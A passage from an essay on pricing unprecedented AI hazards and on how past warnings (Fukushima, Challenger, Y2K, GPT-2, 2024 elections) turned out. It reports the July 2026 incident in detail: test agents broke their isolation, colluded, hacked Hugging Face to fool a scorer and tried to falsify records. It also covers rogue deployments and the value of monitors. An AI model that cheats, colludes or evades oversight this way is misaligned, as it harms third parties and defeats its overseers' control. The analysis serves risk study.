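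Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic or familiar scenarios, but argue that biased speculation is better than none as long as it keeps producing new scenarios. That seems right for making a list of hazards, where a bad entry does little harm. It doesn't follow for adding the scenarios into a total, since each new one adds its own exaggeration.

As with forecasters, the organisers could partly check the underwriters' estimates against similar but more frequent events, such as one faulty update that causes claims at 100 companies. If fewer of these events happen than the underwriters predicted, the organisers could lower the underwriters' other estimates.

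For simplicity, the model also assumes that disasters arrive at a steady rate, though real ones can come in clusters, for example after attackers discover a new technique. Carpenter and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system would avoid the plans people have written about and choose one they haven't imagined, which would be a reason to keep some scenarios private.

### Overanxious estimates

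Carpenter and colleagues look at two cases in which an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay AI.

In the first case, both the writers and the underwriters are too anxious. The process does harm, and an analyst who ignores imagined events has a good chance of avoiding the mistake. If π is 0.25, she has a 75% chance of never adopting the inflated estimate.

An exaggerated scenario distorts the average most when few others have been priced. Suppose a regulator will delay AI if the expected loss from a certain risk exceeds $10 billion a year. The first scenario gives an estimate of $1 billion, and the second, wildly exaggerated, gives $50 billion. The average is $25.5 billion, so the regulator delays AI. If the same exaggeration had come after nine scenarios at $1 billion, the average would have been $5.9 billion. A simple precaution would be to make no major decision until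 the underwriters have priced a reasonable number of scenarios.

In the second case, the writers are anxious but the underwriters are calm. Suppose the writers increase the damage in a story from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the underwriters leave λ at 0.02, the expected loss rises from $2 billion to $20 billion a year. If they decide that such an extreme event is at least ten times rarer, the expected loss doesn't rise. Carpenter and colleagues insist on separate groups because people who didn't write a story have less reason to defend it and can say it will almost never happen.

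Separation is sensible, but the model depends on the underwriters being sceptical in the right way, without evidence that they will be. They still read the same vivid story, and people tend to give too much weight to rare events they read about. The organisers could test for this by giving one team a short version of a scenario and another team a long one with extra plot details. Extra conditions can't make the event more likely, so if the team with the long version gives it a higher probability, the underwriters are responding to the storytelling and the organisers shouldn't use their estimate.

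## How earlier warnings about unprecedented hazards turned out

People who warn about events that have never happened seldom get feedback as clear as the claims that eventually show an insurer it has priced a hazard badly. But many older warnings have now had time to come true or fail, and we can sort them by how much weight people gave the hazard beforehand and whether it then happened.

| Weight beforehand | It happened | It didn't happen |
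|---|---|---|
| Little | A coronavirus pandemic in Britain, the tsunami at Fukushima, the loss of two space shuttles, the attack on Hugging Face | No well-known cases |
| Much | The same tsunami at Onagawa | A swine flu pandemic in 1976, mass computer failure in 2000, mass misuse of GPT-2, AI fakes deciding the 2024 elections |

The upper right-hand cell is empty because hardly anyone writes about dangers that everybody ignored and that never arrived. It would probably be the fullest if such cases were recorded. The table also doesn't show who judged well, since a sensible precaution against a 5% risk will turn out to have been unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

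### Dangers that planners underestimated

In three of these cases, we can compare the number that decision-makers used with what they learned later:

| Hazard | Assumed beforehand | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| New infectious disease in Britain, other than influenza | Up to 200 deaths | About 230,000 deaths |
| Tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi plant | 6.1 metres | About 14 to 15 metres |
| Loss of a space shuttle, per flight | 1 in 100,000, according to managers | 2 in 135 |

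Britain gave pandemics a great deal of weight before 2020. A year before Covid-19, a government review praised the country's "world-leading capabilities", according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. But nearly all of that weight went to influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) reports that in officials' worst-case scenarios for 2019, an influenza pandemic could kill up to 820,000 people, while an outbreak of some other new disease would infect about 2,000 people and kill up to 200.

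The planners had reasons for the second scenario. SARS and MERS, the two dangerous coronaviruses they knew about, had caused outbreaks that health workers could contain, partly because people with SARS were most infectious after they fell ill. The planners wrongly assumed that a new coronavirus could also be contained, but Covid-19 often spread before people felt ill. The Inquiry still concluded that a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable", as The National (2024) reported.

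The influenza plan was also a poor substitute because it assumed that the virus would spread whatever the government did, so officials had prepared more to cope with deaths than to prevent infections. A plan for faulty software updates could be just as poor a substitute for a plan that covers the example hazard, in which many AI agents cause $100 billion in damage at once.

Fukushima's designers in the 1960s assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the waves that reached the area after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The plant's owner, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. That year, a government panel estimated that there was about a 20% chance of a major tsunami earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the ocean trench off Japan's northeast coast. TEPCO's engineers applied this estimate to the plant in 2008 and found that the water could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked an engineering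 society to study the method, and in 2009 TEPCO raised its figure to 6.1 metres. It had built no new defences when the tsunami came in March 2011.

The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi was. Its designers had considered much older tsunamis, including one in 869, and its owner built it 14.8 metres above the sea. The 2011 tsunami rose about 13 metres there, and the reactors shut down safely.

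Even if TEPCO had believed its own engineers, it might have chosen a precaution that didn't prevent the Fukushima accident. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state wasn't liable, because the real tsunami was so much larger than the predicted one that a seawall designed for the prediction would probably have failed. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight buildings would have helped.

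The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers' estimate of one loss in 100,000 flights had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been less than one in a million. If the engineers' estimate of about one in 100 had been right, it would have been about 39%. NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights as about one in ten, higher than even the engineers' estimate. That may be a little too high, since it implies only an 8% chance that the 24 flights before Challenger would all succeed,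 but it is far more believable than one in 100,000.

TEPCO and NASA already employed people with a much better estimate, but the people in charge used a different one. Writing more scenarios wouldn't have fixed this, because scenarios are meant to make up for a lack of imagination, which wasn't the problem at either organisation.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution cite their own cases, in which governments acted against dangers that turned out not to exist. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first collection of neglected warnings, published in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of such false alarms. They received none they considered suitable.

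Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second collection (2013). They drew on a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers had searched the literature and interviewed experts for that article, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk didn't exist.

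| How they classified the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | About a third | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government had acted | Some of the rest | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had looked at only one of several risks | Some of the rest | Nuclear power |
| The precaution might have created another risk | Some of the rest | Nitrites in cured meat |
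| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were American. Regulators required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because they thought it caused cancer in people. They were also slow to allow irradiated food. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return, but the disease did not return.

The swine flu case shows that acting on a warning can be reasonable even if the warning turns out to be false. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. As far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine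 before the programme ended. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign itself led to some deaths.

Ford's decision to vaccinate looks more defensible in a break-even calculation than it does in light of the outcome. The 1968 flu pandemic cost the American economy $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its budget as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 7%. A chance that high was plausible given what scientists knew in March 1976. The calculation leaves out harm from the vaccine, which officials would have had to weigh against a death toll like that of 1968, when 33,000 Americans died.

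The more convincing criticism is about the choice of precaution. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea. Some members considered it during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long. They may have been right, since in 1957 the flu arrived before most people could get a dose, but storing the vaccine would have kept the decision reversible.

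Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected dangers, and that fear of them is misplaced. Their figures don't support so broad a conclusion. The majority of the 88 cases came from a few works, mostly by writers who thought society was too easily frightened. The list is therefore a good test of those writers' claims, which held up poorly, but it isn't a sample of all precautions, so it can't show how often governments act on empty threats.

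The neglected dangers are also a selected sample, because the agency's editors chose them as lessons. Comparing them with a filtered list of the other kind of mistake can't show which kind is more common.

The definition also keeps the count low because it covers only imaginary risks that governments acted against. It leaves out heavy rules against small but real risks, which critics complain about too. It also excludes the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led British parents to have fewer children vaccinated, because no government restricted the vaccine. AI scares could similarly do damage through customers or insurers without any regulator acting.

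Roughly 29 cases remain uncertain. If all of them turned out to be harmless, and governments had acted on every one, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33, or 38% of the list. Some cases may never be resolved, because few people have a reason to pay for proof that a product was safe once a government has banned it.

These objections still allow a more modest conclusion. The danger was real in about a third of these cases, so any claim that a past scare "came to nothing" is worth checking.

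### Why a prevented disaster looks like a false alarm

The best-known alleged false alarm of the computer age is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from $300 billion to $600 billion. When the date came, very little happened. One of the more serious failures was at a hospital in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

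The quiet New Year of 2000 is almost no evidence that the Y2K danger was a myth, though many people concluded that it was. Suppose that without repairs there was a 50% chance of serious disruption, and that the repairs cut it to 1%. A quiet New Year was then 99% likely, compared with 100% if the danger had never existed. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely on 31 December should still have thought them about equally likely on 2 January.

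The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had made few preparations for the Y2K bug also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. The usual reply is that they depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that large software companies had made for everybody. Both points seem right. The comparison is a fair argument against the most expensive repair programmes, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

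The people who did the Y2K repairs had the most direct evidence, because they could set the clock forward on a test system and see what broke, and they found real faults. Y2K was probably a real hazard on which some organisations overspent.

Evidence that a safeguard prevented harm is easy to lose. If a monitor stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files, the developer will notice nothing unusual unless it records what the monitor blocked and tests what the agent would have done otherwise. Without such records, ten years in which safeguards prevented harm would look the same as ten years in which nobody needed them.

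### AI warnings from 2019 to early 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had built a copy with about $50,000 worth of computing.

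OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, but it was right, though early, about language models in general, since people now use far better ones for every misuse it listed. The precaution only delayed one version of one model by nine months, and it probably did more harm to the credibility of later warnings than to research.

Fears about the 2024 elections were more widespread. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation, including the AI-made kind, as the most severe global risk over the next two years. Some incidents did happen, including one in which thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call from a fake Joe Biden telling them not to vote in the primary.

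But nobody has shown that AI fakes changed the result of a major election that year. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 AI-made items that went viral around the British, French and European Parliament elections, but no sign that they had a meaningful effect on the results. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes. About half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

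The experts seem to have given this hazard too much weight for 2024, though the evidence is imperfect. Researchers can't see private messages, and the effect of a fake that moved one voter in 1,000 would be very hard to detect. Some of the precautions may also have worked, as with Y2K. Twenty technology companies promised in February to look for deceptive election content. That promise probably doesn't explain most of the calm, because many tools for making fakes stayed freely available.

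Warnings about hacking have held up better. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 researchers, predicted that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and let more people carry them out. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got into a few of the organisations.

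In April 2026, Anthropic warned that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reshape cybersecurity, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure important software first. The AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. But the institute couldn't determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported in the trade press.

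Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking benchmarks and that its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and came to a mixed conclusion. The jump in the ability to exploit software flaws was real and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because the organisations with access had also started spending much more on looking for them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism over the model, put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

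Acting on the warning had drawbacks. In June, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, the American government imposed export controls on both models. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, including its own staff, until the government lifted the controls two weeks later.

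The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Anthropic was right that models were becoming much better at hacking, and by December two OpenAI models could break into the institute's hardened test network. But a dangerous ability doesn't automatically produce a disaster, as the sceptics argued. As with the Y2K repairs, it is hard to tell whether the early access prevented a disaster or whether none would have happened anyway.

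### The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of warnings about AI agents that act against their instructions. Researchers had predicted something like it for years, and Kahn and Forlini write that people often dismissed them as alarmist. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it an "open secret" among developers that such an incident was coming. Before Hugging Face knew whose agents were responsible, it wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting.

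METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contains the most precise of the earlier warnings. METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that small rogue deployments were plausible, but that the agents couldn't yet make them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

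In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to be isolated from the others. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. METR found that about 1,200 agents discovered how to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the group.

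Only a small share of the agents took part, but more than half of those that joined the discussion also joined the attack. This suggests that agents can draw each other into misbehaviour. An assessor who treated each agent's disobedience as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of 700 disobeying together. At least one agent refused after recognising the activity as malicious.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

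OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were the attackers.

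Even people who had expected an incident were wrong about its details. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five mistaken assumptions in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She had expected a few agents rather than hundreds, little communication between them, and an attempt to steal answers. She hadn't expected agents to make sacrifices for one another or to try to falsify records of their actions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* similarly wrote that people had predicted the general pattern but not how it would unfold.

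The harm was small compared with what people fear. The agents reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models. Dubach (2026) adds that they reached five customer datasets and that no unauthorised changes to Hugging Face's software reached users. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found its agents had entered accounts on four other companies' services. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded achieved nothing. Whenever the agents issued a destructive command to its cloud systems, they asked only for a simulation.

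The agents disobeyed, and did so in large numbers, which are the second and third steps of the example hazard. They did not take the fourth step, destroying something valuable. This is only mildly reassuring, because they had no reason to destroy anything, and agents with a different goal might have had one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI was lucky the agents had hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

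To Cotra personally, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. That estimate is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. Her more specific concern, which is easier to assess, is that a later group of agents might try to hide from people and give no such clear warning. The agents in this incident were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

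The account of the incident also has gaps. METR's investigators looked mainly at one week, couldn't question the model that did most of the work, and relied on AI to read transcripts that were too long for people to read themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted.

### What a record of warnings cannot show

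These cases are famous because something memorable happened, so the share that came true is a poor guide to how often such warnings are right. Suppose people gave 1,000 warnings about new technologies and 20 came true. If historians remember 15 of those 20 and only 15 of the 980 that failed, half of the remembered warnings will have been right, compared with 2% of all the warnings. Someone collecting embarrassing predictions could just as easily produce a list in which every warning failed.

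Nobody knows how many warnings and reassurances have been forgotten. TEPCO's 2008 calculation became famous because a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. Engineers at other companies have presumably calculated alarming figures for events that never happened, and no court has had a reason to examine their files.

Vague predictions make the problem worse, because people can count almost anything as a hit. If the prediction was that an AI system would "go rogue", people would disagree about whether the July agents confirmed it. The security researcher Alan Woodward told Scientific American that they had not gone rogue, because OpenAI gave them a task and they cheated at it. Hobbhahn thought the term fitted, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task.

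A warning without a deadline also can't be refuted, because what it warns of could still happen later. The warning about GPT-2, for example, can be judged a false alarm in 2019 and foresight in 2026. Cotra predicted that within six months, by the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to set up a covert, lasting deployment inside an AI company. The deadline makes this prediction easier to test, but scorers would still have to agree on what "able" means if no agents have tried.

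People who expected the July attack have earned some trust in their predictions of how agents behave under pressure to pass a test, but, as with other forecasting records, that success isn't a reason to trust their predictions about extinction.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of AI warnings and how they turned out. Incident databases start from events, so they leave out every warning that did not come true. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, but those predictions were not about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored forecasts of AI progress, on questions its organisers chose.

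A researcher could start by choosing which warnings to study, such as all those in the major AI reports of 2018 and 2019, before looking at any outcomes. One group would rewrite each warning as a claim about when the harm would happen and how large it would be, and another would judge whether the claim came true. Cases like Y2K, where people acted on the warning, would need a separate category, because the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether the warning was right.
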